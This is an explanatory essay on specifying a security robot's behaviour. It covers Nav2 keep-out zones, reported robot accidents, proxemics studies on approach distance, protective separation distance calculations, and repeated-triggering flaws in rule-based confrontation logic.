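Nav2 is open-source navigation software for ROS 2, a common framework for robot programs. It uses costmaps, grids that give each cell a number for how strongly the robot should avoid it. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains how to make a zone that the robot must not enter. The user copies the map as an image, opens it in an ordinary picture editor and paints the area black. The software converts the paint to values from 0 to 100. The robot must never enter areas marked 100, and it may enter areas marked 1 to 99 but should not linger there.

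The user can instead mark only the lanes that the robot may use, which puts everything else off limits. The difference matters most for places nobody thought of, which the robot may enter under painted zones but not under lanes. Lanes suit a robot that must stay inside the building, since nobody has to list the pavement, the yard and the neighbour's car park. But a robot confined to narrow lanes can't approach an intruder between the racks.

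Nav2 keeps one costmap for planning routes and another for immediate steering. If the user adds a zone only to the planning costmap, the robot plans a route around the zone but may clip it while avoiding an obstacle. If the zone is only in the steering costmap, the planned route may lead into an area the robot will not enter. The tutorial recommends adding the zone to both in most cases.

The default settings contain other assumptions. The table below draws on Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters*, *Costmap Filter Info Server*, *Speed Filter Parameters* and *Zone Parameter Filter Parameters*.

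| Situation | What happens by default | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The user paints an area mid-grey | The area becomes "unknown" | Users want only "free" and "keep out" |
| The robot drives along the edge of a zone | With some planners, only its centre stays out | Part of the robot may hang over the line |
| The robot is already inside a zone | The zone stays fully forbidden | The robot never ends up inside one |
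| The user doesn't state what a painted mask is for | The mask counts as a keep-out mask | Unlabelled masks mark forbidden areas |
| A speed limit comes out as zero | The robot has no speed limit | Nobody uses zero to mean "stop" |
| A zone changes a setting that has no listed normal value | The reset does not restore the setting | The user has listed every normal value |

A robot 80 cm wide could extend 40 cm over the edge of a zone while its centre stayed outside. Most people who tell a robot to keep out of a room mean the whole robot. The user can prevent this overlap by adding a buffer around the zone, like the one Nav2 adds around ordinary obstacles.

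A robot can end up inside a zone if its position estimate drifts or somebody pushes it there. Nav2 has an override that replaces the ban with a very high cost, so that the robot leaves as soon as possible. The override is off by default, but the sample configuration on the same page turns it on. Two engineers could therefore get opposite behaviour if one copied the sample and the other relied on the defaults.

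The rule about zero matters because Nav2 calculates speed limits from the paint:

speed limit = base + multiplier × mask value

Suppose the user sets the base to 100 and the multiplier to −1, with limits as percentages of top speed. A mask value of 60 gives a limit of 40%, and a value of 99 gives 1%. A value of 100 gives zero, which Nav2 treats as no restriction. A user might use the darkest paint where the robot should barely move, such as the floor outside a nursery, and the robot would cross it at full speed.

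A speed limit set as a percentage also depends on the robot's top speed. Half speed is 0.75 metres per second for a robot that can do 1.5, but 1.5 for a replacement that can do 3. The speed filter only publishes its limit as a message, so the limit has no effect unless somebody has set up the controller (the program that steers the robot) to receive that message.

Keep-out zones restrict only where the robot drives. A zone over the pavement keeps the robot indoors, but it doesn't stop the robot from rolling up to the glass and questioning a pedestrian. The rule about whom to approach needs the same boundary. If the software stores a separate copy of the boundary for each rule, somebody may move one and forget the other.

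### Accidents on permitted ground

A robot can also fail in a place where it is supposed to be. Security robots are still uncommon. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) cites Proof News, which counted at least 21 systems across the United States in the past decade. The news reports show what can go wrong but not how often it happens.

In July 2017 a Knightscope K5 fell into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and retail complex in Washington, D.C. Bisnow's *Suicide Robot* reports that engineers had accompanied the robot around the site to map its route, but on its first day without them it left that route and went down some steps into the water. In Robitzski's *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*, a Knightscope spokesperson says the software had failed to detect a wheel skid on loose brick, which made the drop-detection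 system unsuitable there. According to Keating's *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself* (2017), the company said the robot was still mapping the grounds when it fell.

On either account, this was a sensing failure, and a keep-out zone over the steps might not have prevented it. Robots often estimate their movement partly from how far their wheels turn, so an undetected skid can make the position estimate wrong. The robot would then avoid the wrong area and could still drive onto the steps.

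Knightscope and a boy's mother gave conflicting accounts of an earlier accident, in which a K5 and the 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in California on 7 July 2016. Knightscope (2016) said in its incident report that the robot veered left to avoid the child, that he then ran backwards into it, and that the robot stopped. The mother told ABC7 that the robot hit his head and kept moving forward (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). She also said that it ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break.

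If the mother is right, the robot's sensing failed, because it did not register a child in its path or under its wheels. In the company's account, the robot detected the child and reacted, although its sensors registered no vibration alert from the collision. But that account also seems to include a semantic failure, because the robot resumed its patrol once the family had picked up the boy and the path was clear, whereas a human guard would have stayed to find out whether he was hurt.

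Robots were still hitting everyday objects in 2026. Kim (2026) reports in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'* that a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, hit a folding table on 28 September and broke about 20 flowerpots. This was a sensing failure, because the robot had not recognised the lower part of the table as an obstacle. The table was there for a campaign to promote flowers and farm produce, so a map made beforehand would probably not have shown it. In Chicago, 404 Media reported that a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through a bus shelter. That was probably a sensing failure too, since the shelter was made of glass.

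### Physical reach and permission

A costmap shows where the robot can drive without hitting anything, not where it should go. The open doors of a private office and a storeroom look much the same in a laser scan. Driving and recording may also need separate permissions. The Washington robot had 360-degree cameras and audio recording, according to Bisnow. A robot with that equipment could film a private office from the corridor even if a keep-out zone stopped it from going in.

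In early November 2017, the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, began using a K5 security robot in its car park and on the pavements around its city block. On 1 December, the city's public works department told the shelter that the robot was operating in the public right-of-way without proper approval, according to San Francisco Business Times' *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (2017). The shelter faced a penalty of up to $1,000 a day.

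The shelter's president, Jennifer Scarlett, had complained that needles, tents and bicycles made the pavements unusable, and the robot patrolled those pavements. Nothing in these reports suggests that its sensors failed or that its route was a mistranslation. The shelter had asked for a patrol that it had no permission to run. One could still call this a semantic failure if "patrol around our building" tacitly meant "where the city lets us". The shelter took the robot off the pavements when the city objected, which gives that reading some support.

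The boundary also affected people who had no say in it. KTVU's *SF SPCA's robot security scaled back after criticism* reported that a large homeless camp was gone and one tent remained across the street, where the robot did not go. Scarlett said it was unclear whether the robot had caused the change. Morris (2017), in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*, reports that Knightscope denied the shelter had brought in the robot to clear homeless people from the area. The shelter gave up the robot altogether after receiving hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism.

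On 13 September 2022, a Serve delivery robot in Los Angeles reached police tape outside Hollywood High School, where police were responding to a report of a shooting that turned out to be a hoax. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Delivery robot goes through crime scene* describes how the robot paused, then drove on when a cameraperson lifted the tape. Serve told TechCrunch that a remote human operator, not the self-driving system, had decided to cross.

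A Serve spokesperson told VICE that the company's standard procedure was to take another route and not cross barrier tape. In a statement in Gizmodo, the company blamed "human error in navigating a blockage", so sensing wasn't the problem. The operator may have taken the raised tape as an invitation, which it would have been if a police officer had raised it. If so, the operator misunderstood what the raised tape meant. Software could easily make the same mistake, because the way ahead is physically clear once somebody lifts the tape.

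### Boundaries that change

Some boundaries depend on the time of day. Suppose the guard robot may use a 60-metre corridor at night but must leave by 6:00, when the staff arrive. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs two minutes to drive through. If it enters at 5:59, it will be halfway along when the ban begins. In Nav2, with the override off, the planner may then find no permitted way out, leaving the robot stuck in the corridor as the staff arrive. To prevent this, the software should check when the robot will leave the corridor as well as when it enters.

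A robot's permission to enter a pedestrian crossing changes every minute or so. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* describes a robot that crossed on red in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine passengers were injured, according to the bus operator. Starship said the robot had misread the signal, citing the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Although this was a sensing failure, the company's immediate response was to change where its robots could go, by routing them away from the junction.

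A place may also have room for one robot but not for ten. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a group of Coco delivery robots crowded a pavement after several rerouted at once on leaving their station. Coco called it a deployment error and gave few details. If each robot was following a permitted route, the failure was semantic, because the rules didn't limit how many robots could use the same stretch at once.

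Emergencies can close an area without notice. On 15 June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot rolled into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, where officers were investigating a possible weapons-related incident. Prada (2026) reports in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* that officers repeatedly ordered the robot to turn round and that it stayed even after they set off a flashbang. A technician eventually took it away in a truck. DoorDash said the robot had behaved exactly as designed by stopping and waiting.

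If that is accurate, the failure was semantic. A robot that stops when it cannot proceed is usually safe, but the rule works only if the robot stops somewhere harmless. The officers needed this robot to leave, and their spoken orders had no effect on it.

An emergency may also require the robot to break its normal rules. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2021), in *Expect the Unexpected*, imagine a robot assistant in a shopping mall during a fire. If its software limits it to a slow walking speed, it may block people trying to escape, so it may need permission to move faster. A guard robot might likewise have to cross a keep-out zone to clear a fire exit.

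Someone has to decide who can lift these limits and which limits they can lift. If any fire alarm cancels every boundary, a burglar can set off an alarm to send the robot out of the storeroom. A narrower rule might let the alarm raise the speed limit and open the shortest way to a parking place clear of the exits, while keeping the ban on the street. The emergency permissions also need to expire, or the robot will patrol for the rest of the night without its usual limits after a false alarm.

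## "Approach": how close, how fast and from which side

The guard robot must approach anyone it meets on ground where it may drive and ask them questions. A human guard would walk up at an ordinary pace, from a side where the person could see them, and stop a step or two away. If the person hurried off, the guard would decide at some point whether to keep following. To do the same, the robot needs at least a stopping distance, a speed, a direction of approach and a condition for giving up.

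The factory specification by Grimm and colleagues gives a distance, "within 3 feet", but no speed or side. It also needs a minimum distance, because a robot that stops ten centimetres from the person's chest is still within 3 feet. The rule must also specify which points on the robot and the person to measure between. If the software measures from the centre of a robot 80 cm long, a reading of three feet puts the robot's front only 51 cm from the person.

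### Hall's zones and the three-foot rule

Three feet is 0.91 metres. Proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, provides one way to judge whether that is too close. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who introduced the term, described four zones around a person in 1966. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) gives them in centimetres.

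| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0–46 cm | Close relationships |
| Personal | 46–122 cm | Friends |
| Social | 122–210 cm | More formal dealings |
| Public | Above 210 cm | Louder voices, little eye contact |

Three feet falls in the zone for friends. A stranger who stood that close to ask for identification would seem pushy, and a robot may too. The robot's scanner can read a pass from ten feet (3.05 metres), so the robot would come closer mainly to talk, because people in the public zone have to raise their voices. It could therefore look for a pass from three metres away and drive nearer only if it found none and needed to talk.

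Writing "social distance" into the specification instead of a number would still leave the stopping distance unclear. *Understanding Dynamic Human-Robot Proxemics in the Case of Four-Legged Canine-Inspired Robots* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives Hall's social zone as 4 to 12 feet, so it ends at 3.66 metres, not 2.1. Two developers could both follow Hall and choose stopping distances more than two metres apart.

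### Preferred distances in 42 countries

Sorokowska and colleagues asked 8,943 people in 42 countries how close others should come. Each person looked at a drawing of two figures with a scale from 0 to 220 cm between them, imagined being one of the figures, and marked where the other should stop for a comfortable conversation. The average was 135.1 cm for a stranger, 91.7 cm for an acquaintance and 31.9 cm for someone they were close to. The factory robot stops at three feet (91.4 cm), almost exactly the average for an acquaintance.

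The distance people preferred to keep from strangers differed significantly between countries. People in warmer places let strangers come closer, by about 0.8 cm for each degree of average temperature. Women wanted strangers to stay 3.7 cm farther away than men did. Age had no clear effect on this distance.

The survey cannot test Smart and colleagues' example of the United States and Japan, because it had 424 participants from the United States and none from Japan. Hall's theory wouldn't distinguish between the two countries, since he classed both North America and Asia as "noncontact" cultures. Sorokowska and colleagues doubt that this classification fits Asia, where earlier studies gave mixed results.

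How far people in a country stand from strangers is also a poor guide to how far they stand from people they know well. According to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017), Romanians wanted to stand farthest from strangers but were among those who stood closest to people they knew well. The Romanian sample had only 56 people, 48 of them women, so the country's exact rank means little. But the pattern could still matter for a guard robot that meets the same night shift for months. The robot may start as a stranger and become more like an acquaintance, so a stopping distance chosen for the first week may seem oddly formal a year later.

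People gave these preferences on paper, where they could not choose more than 220 cm and the drawing did not show whether the other person was a man or a woman. Preferences also change. *COVID-19 and social distancing* (2024) compared a survey from two years before the pandemic with one from May and June 2021, nearly 14,000 cases in all, and found that preferred distances had risen by 54% worldwide. A rise of that size would raise the preferred distance for a stranger from 135 cm to 208 cm. A robot programmed in 2019 to keep the preferred distance could therefore have been coming too close by 2021.

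### Distances from robots

People may want a different distance from a robot than from a person. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) tested 30 people who walked up to a robot or had it come to them, either by itself or under remote control. People who had owned pets or worked with robots needed less space. When the robot's head pointed at their faces instead of their legs, women wanted more distance and men wanted less. People with negative attitudes towards robots wanted more space when the robot approached them.

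In *Human-robot proxemics*, Mumm and Mutlu (2011) varied how likeable a humanoid robot was and whether it met people's gaze. Participants who disliked the robot moved farther away when it looked at them more, while those who liked it kept the same distance. A guard robot has to point its camera at people, and few of them will enjoy being questioned, so they will probably react to it as participants did to the disliked robot.

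In a newer experiment, Xu and colleagues had 32 people carry a cup across a room while Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, walked through the same space. Participants' closest distance to the robot averaged 1.32 metres when it pointed its camera arm at them and 1.10 metres when it didn't. The 12 participants with robot experience stayed slightly farther away (1.24 metres) than the other 20 (1.16 metres). Takayama and Pantofaru found the opposite, but the difference here could easily be chance. Participants also chose their own path past Spot, which is easier than standing still while a robot approaches.

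*SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often keep farther away from tall robots, although experiments have not always confirmed an effect of height. Its own experiment used Ameca, a stationary humanoid 187 cm tall. Nineteen seated people chatted with it for three minutes at each of four distances. They rated their comfort out of ten at 8.3 from two metres, 7.7 from both 1.5 metres and one metre, and 7.6 from half a metre. Distance had a significant effect overall, but no two distances differed significantly. Everyone started at two metres and moved closer, so they may have got used to the robot, which would hide some of the discomfort of being near it.

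The closest match to a guard's approach is the experiment by Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*. A humanoid 1.18 metres tall walked at 0.4 metres per second straight towards each of 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it just before it came uncomfortably close. The trials used four arm positions and two room widths, 2.5 and 5 metres.

| Arms | Forward reach | Average stopping distance (narrow / wide room) | Distance far enough for 80% |
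|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 / 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 / 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Extended | 35 cm | 76 / 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 / 98 cm | 147 cm |

Gao and colleagues measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. Straight arms brought the robot's hands 45 cm closer to the person, but the average stopping distance grew by only 31 to 36 cm, so the average participant let the hands come closer than they had let the body. The more cautious participants did not. The distance that suited 80% of people grew by 59 cm, an increase that a robot designed around the average would not allow for.

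With its arms down, the small humanoid could come within three feet and satisfy about 80% of these people. The same distance shouldn't be assumed to suit a guard robot, because the participants were mostly young, had volunteered, expected the robot and could stop it with a click. Someone alone in a dark warehouse has none of these comforts, and the robot approaching them may be much larger. For a guard robot, the 135 cm that people want between themselves and a stranger seems a safer starting point than the 62 cm that volunteers accepted from a small robot.

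### From which side

Direction matters too, but the experiments give fewer numbers for it. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a paper on wearable robot arms, cites earlier work in which the direction of approach strongly affected comfort. It also describes controllers that make a robot approach slowly, signal what it is about to do and adjust to the way a person is facing.

To adjust to the way a person is facing, the robot has to detect it. Grimm and colleagues' list includes whether a person is vertical, prone or sitting, but not which way they face. Their robot looks for a person-shaped blob, which is much the same from the front as from behind. An order to "approach from the front" would therefore need an extra item in the specification and probably a better detector.

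Models of personal space often extend farther in front of a person than behind. Gao and colleagues, who tested only frontal approaches, borrow one such model as an illustration, with proportions of 1 to the front, 0.67 to the side and 0.50 to the rear. If an engineer used that shape with 1.35 metres in front, the robot could come within 0.90 metres at the side and 0.68 metres from behind. It would come closest where the person can't see it, which is the opposite of what the owner wants. People may tolerate a robot that close behind them in a queue, but it would frighten a lone worker at night.

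The robot's own orientation also affects how much distance people keep. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people kept 1.35 metres away when Spot walked sideways, compared with 1.10 metres when it walked forwards or backwards. They may have found the sideways movement hard to predict, or they may have been reacting to a robot that faced them, because in those trials its front pointed towards the side where they walked.

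In a warehouse, the robot's position in the aisle also affects how easily a person can leave. A robot 80 cm wide in the middle of a 2.5-metre aisle leaves 85 cm on each side, so anyone going past has to come close to it. If it keeps close to one rack, it leaves about 1.7 metres on the other side. An employee would want that gap, but the owner might prefer the robot to block a burglar's way out. The robot has to choose its position before it has identified the person.

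In Gao and colleagues' study, 36 of the 41 participants felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room than in the wide one, and comfort ratings were slightly lower there. Yet participants did not stop the robot detectably farther away in the narrow room. A developer who measured only stopping distance might wrongly conclude that aisle width doesn't matter.

### Speed and the protective separation distance

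When Gao and colleagues asked participants what had influenced their decision to stop the robot, 35 of the 41 chose its speed, second only to distance. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people felt less comfortable around faster robots and preferred to pass them at a greater distance. These findings support slow approaches but don't set a speed limit. Engineers can get one from industrial robot safety, where speed and separation monitoring keeps a robot far enough from people to stop before it reaches them.

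The minimum is the protective separation distance, *S*ₚ. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists its parts:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

- *S*ₕ is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes.
- *S*ᵣ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- *S*ₛ is the robot's braking distance.
- *C* allows for how far a hand or another part of the body can reach in before the sensor registers it.
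- *Z*_d and *Z*_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the guard robot drives at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.5 seconds. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that the standard ISO 13855 sets for a walking person, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). In the 0.8 seconds before the robot stops, the person covers 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 metres. The robot covers 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 metres while reacting and 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 metres while braking. Together they cover 1.83 metres, so the robot must start to react at least that far from the person, before any margins are added.

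The person's walking accounts for 70% of that distance. Slowing the robot still shortens the distance greatly, because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. The table assumes the same reaction time and braking strength at every speed.

| Robot speed | Person walks | Robot travels | Separation before margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.68 m | 0.09 m | 0.77 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.21 m | 1.09 m |
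| 1 m/s | 1.28 m | 0.55 m | 1.83 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.68 m | 1.01 m | 2.69 m |

The last row shows the constant driving speed in the Carnegie Mellon patrol requirements. A robot approaching someone at that speed would have to start braking before it came within 2.69 metres of them.

The calculation also works in reverse. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the current separation *S* to find the robot's maximum safe speed towards a person. With a person's speed *v*ₕ, a reaction time *T*ᵣ, a braking rate *a* and a single margin *C*, the result is:

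*v*_max = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

In the example, *a* is 2 metres per second squared. With no margin, the formula gives 1 metre per second at a separation of 1.83 metres, as it should. At three feet it gives only 0.36 metres per second.

Reaction time is easy to underestimate because it includes any delay caused by the person detector missing someone for a few video frames. Every extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the required distance at 1 metre per second. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the worst time they have measured.

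The person's speed is an assumption as well. For people working beside a robot arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* uses 0.8 metres per second, half the standard walking speed. With steady braking, its example values give a separation of about 35 cm, including margins. By the same formula, the guard robot would need a separation of 2.95 metres from an intruder running towards it at 3 metres per second, so a developer who copied the 35 cm figure into the guard robot would create a serious safety problem.

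### Safe distances and polite distances

The separation calculation was originally in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. In February 2025, ISO (2025) moved most of its requirements into a new edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2, where a mandatory annex covers the separation distance. The standard is for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and allow only working adults near the robot. It does not apply to law enforcement. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the companion standard, ISO 10218-1, also excludes service robots meant to interact with the public and applications on mobile platforms. A guard robot that drives up to unknown people therefore probably falls outside the standard, although its developer can still use the formula.

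Whether safety or politeness sets the tighter limit depends on the robot's speed. At 1 metre per second, the example robot needs a safety distance of 1.83 metres, more than the 1.35 metres that people on average want from a stranger. The two distances are equal at about 0.68 metres per second. Below that speed, the formula allows the robot to come closer than most people would like. It would even permit the three-foot rule if the robot covered the last stretch at no more than 0.36 metres per second. Adding margins would lower these speeds but not change the pattern.

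The formula also has no term for surprise. A robot could satisfy it while coming up behind someone in the dark or trapping them in a dead-end aisle. Another method in the industrial standards, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people if the contact is gentle enough not to injure them. That makes sense for a robot arm passing parts to a worker, but bumping into people, even harmlessly, is not a proper way for a guard robot to approach them.

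A common way to combine speed and distance is to slow the robot gradually as the distance shrinks. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot arm that moves at normal speed while people stay outside a warning zone, slows in proportion to their distance once someone enters it, and stops when someone enters a smaller protective zone. Similarly, the guard could drive at 1 metre per second until it is three metres away, then slow gradually to a stop at 1.4 metres.

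Under this rule, a robot whose own movement closes the gap never quite reaches 1.4 metres, because its speed falls in proportion to the distance left. After about four and a half seconds it is 10 cm short, and after about eight seconds, 1 cm short. If the next instruction is "on reaching 1.4 metres, ask for a pass", the robot may stand silently in front of the person for a long time. The developer has to add a tolerance, such as counting anything under 1.5 metres as close enough.

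### When to give up

A person who finds three feet too close will step back. Under the factory rule, the robot is then too far away and must move forward again. It could keep following the person this way until they reached a wall. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a mouse click stopped the robot, but a warehouse employee wouldn't have that option. The robot should therefore treat a step back as a request to stop.

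If a person walks away at 1.6 metres per second and the robot follows at 1, the gap grows by 6 metres every ten seconds and the robot never reaches them. The experience is worse for someone walking at 0.9 metres per second. A robot that starts three metres too far behind needs 30 seconds to catch up and follows them for 30 metres, and an employee on the way to the exit would feel hunted. The rule needs a time or distance limit, and the robot should tell a human guard when it reaches that limit.

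A time limit alone isn't enough for someone lying on the floor after a fall. They won't answer, so the robot would drive off after 20 seconds. The specification already distinguishes people who are prone, and for them the robot should stay and call for help.

Spoken requests are harder to interpret. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) examined 132 cases in which people directing a remote robot told it to stop. In 113 of them the speaker seemed to want only a halt, while in 19 the word began a correction of an earlier instruction. "Stop" can also mean pause, abandon the task or never do that again. The speakers were in charge of the robot and searching a building with it, so the proportions may be quite different among people a robot is approaching. In 14 cases the robot had already finished moving. Someone who says "stop" to a guard robot that is standing still and asking questions probably wants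 it to stop asking them.

Halting at once is right under most of these readings. Abandoning the encounter is riskier, because a burglar can say "stop" as easily as an employee can. The robot could halt, keep its distance and let a human guard decide what to do next. A rule for "approach" might then look like this:

1. From three metres away, look for a valid pass. If there is one, come no closer.
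2. Otherwise, slow to 0.5 metres per second or less and drive to 1.4 metres, measured from the robot's front to the nearest part of the person.
3. Come from the side the person is facing, and leave them at least a metre to walk past.
4. If the person steps back or says "stop", halt and ask from there.
5. After 20 seconds without an answer, or if the person leaves, give up and alert the human guard. If the person is lying down, stay and call for help.

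The values are only examples, and somebody would have to choose and test each one. The rule also covers only a single encounter and doesn't specify whether the robot should approach the same person again later.

### A fixed distance, a learned one or one for each person

The fixed distance of 1.4 metres in this rule is easy to inspect and test, but using it means assuming that one distance suits every person and situation. Gao and colleagues offer a better way to choose the distance, which is to decide what share of people it should satisfy. Setting that share at 80% means accepting that one person in five would have stopped the robot sooner. A warehouse owner may well have a view on the right share even without one on the right distance.

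Even then, the number applies only to the posture in which the robot was measured. In Gao and colleagues' planning example, the distance was 0.88 metres with the robot's arms down. A robot that relied on that figure with its arms straight could drive to 1.10 metres from a person, where 36% of people would have wanted it to stop sooner. If it lowered its arms first, the share fell to 8%. Many guard robots have no arms, but a raised camera or a flashing light might have a similar effect.

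A robot could instead learn its distances from examples. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks where people stand around a robot arm, turns their positions into a heat map and proposes new safety zones from it. This assumes that people will keep standing where they stood before. That is reasonable for factory workers at their stations, but an intruder is more likely to turn up where the map shows nobody. Examples of human guards approaching people would fit the task better, but the robot would also learn the guards' habits, including any habit of standing closer to cleaners than to managers.

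The last option is to adjust the distance to each person. Basing the adjustment on general characteristics gains little. In the survey by Sorokowska and colleagues, men and women differed by less than 4 cm in their distance from strangers, which is smaller than the position error of many robots. Individuals differ far more, so the robot would have to respond to the particular person in front of it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, pointing the camera at people added 22 cm to the average distance, but the standard deviation between measurements was 37 cm.

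Kushina and colleagues tried to use eye-tracking glasses to detect whether a person was comfortable near a robot. Their best model, a decision tree, relied most on how small the pupils became and was correct about two times in three. The person has to wear the glasses, so the method would not work on an intruder. It also depends on a fixed threshold for comfort. An earlier study of conversations between people had counted only a rating of 10 out of 10 as comfortable, but Kushina and colleagues expected lower scores with a robot and set the threshold at 8. Under the stricter threshold, the same person at the same distance could count as uncomfortable.

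Watching for a step back is probably the most practical adjustment for a guard robot, because it needs no glasses and no guesses about age or nationality. It assumes that people step back when they are uncomfortable, but an employee with a rack behind them cannot, and a burglar may step back just to keep the robot away.

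## "Question anyone it sees": when to ask again

After the guard robot has questioned someone, it needs a rule for what to do when it meets that person again. The factory specification by Grimm and colleagues has no such rule, so their robot would confront the same person endlessly.

### The loop in the factory rules

The loop comes from the rule "confront a person after detecting one". Suppose an employee with a valid pass is packing boxes at a bench at ten in the evening. The robot's camera detects a person, so the robot drives over, asks for a pass and reads a valid one, say, five seconds later. It should then return to its patrol, but the camera still detects a person, so the rule applies again. Because the robot is already close enough to ask at once, it will ask about twelve times a minute for as long as the employee stays at the bench, and the rest of the factory will go unpatrolled.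 A thief's accomplice with a valid pass could keep the robot busy all night by standing in front of it.

The rule that the robot always patrols doesn't prevent this, because the specification doesn't rank patrolling above confronting. If patrolling took priority after each check, the robot would leave but question the employee again on every lap, which on a twenty-minute circuit means three times an hour.

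The definition of "detect" requires the sensors to register a "new object", but whether this prevents the loop depends on what the developer chooses as the baseline for "new". A person never appears on the building's blueprint, so a robot that compares against it would treat them as new all night. A robot that compares each camera image with the previous one would treat them as new for a fraction of a second, and again each time they step out from behind a pillar.

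Grimm and colleagues repair the rules by adding another verb, "track", but do not define it. A simple tracker links each detection to one in the previous image. At ten images a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 cm between images, so the software can treat a detection within 30 cm of the last one as the same person and give that person a number. The robot marks the number of each person it questions, and the rule changes to "confront a person after detecting one who has no mark".

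That ends the loop at the bench, but the mark lasts only while the person stays in view. Someone who walks behind a rack for five seconds could come out anywhere within eight metres, so the tracker would give them a new number and the robot would question them again.

Grimm and colleagues say that handling a second person requires another rule and a modifier for the number of people. Under the original rules, a robot that always picks the nearest person would never move on from the first. Tracking lets it move on to the second, provided that person has waited. Smart and colleagues add that a robot may detect everyone in a group correctly and still have no rule for approaching each of them.

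The pass check also has to count people, because otherwise one valid pass in range could clear everyone near the scanner. When an employee and a stranger walk close together, their tracks can swap, which gives the stranger the employee's mark.

### Coming into view and being in view

The loop arises because "sees" has two readings. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) studies the "if this, then that" rules people use to automate their homes. It distinguishes events, which happen at an instant ("the doorbell rings"), from states, which are true or false over a period ("it is raining"). For the guard robot, "sees" could mean the event of someone coming into view or the state of someone being in view. Programmers who put traffic law into code face the same counting problem, since one long stretch above the speed limit could be a single offence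 or hundreds.

If the software repeatedly checks a state and acts each time it is true, it produces the loop at the bench. The event reading avoids that loop but fails in other ways. A detector that loses a person for one video frame creates a new event when it finds them again. If someone comes into view while the robot is questioning a colleague, the event occurs when the robot can't act on it, and no second event follows.

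The robot can also miss someone who comes into view just before closing time. In one experiment, Huang and Cakmak showed 42 people a rule that turns on the lights if "I arrive at home" and the time is between 6 and 11 pm. They asked what would happen if the person arrived at 5 pm. Taken literally, the rule leaves the lights off, because the arrival is over before 6 pm. Only 24 people gave that answer. Another 10 expected the lights to come on at some time between 6 and 11 pm, and 8 expected them to come on at exactly 6 pm. Similarly, if someone comes into the guard robot's view at 17:55 and "after hours" starts at 18:00, the robot will never question them under the event reading, however long they stay in view. The warehouse owner would probably expect the robot to question them once after hours begins, just as 18 of the 42 people expected the lights to come on.

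In the other experiment, 60 people said when a rule would start to act. For "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", 46 said it could act at any time during that hour. For "if it is raining", only 6 gave the equivalent answer. The rest split almost evenly among the moment the rain starts, within a minute, and within ten minutes. Both triggers are states with the same grammar, so grammar alone did not determine how people read them. Some participants said that rain is vaguer than a clock time. Whether a robot "sees" a person half hidden behind a rack is similarly vague.

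*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) sorted the mistakes in such rules into ten classes and tested them on 153 people. Most classes made it harder for people to predict what a rule would do. The guard robot's flaw matches the class called "repeated triggering", which Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*. Their example is a rule that orders a pizza if the user comes within a mile of a pizza shop. The user stays within that distance for some time, so the system orders many pizzas.

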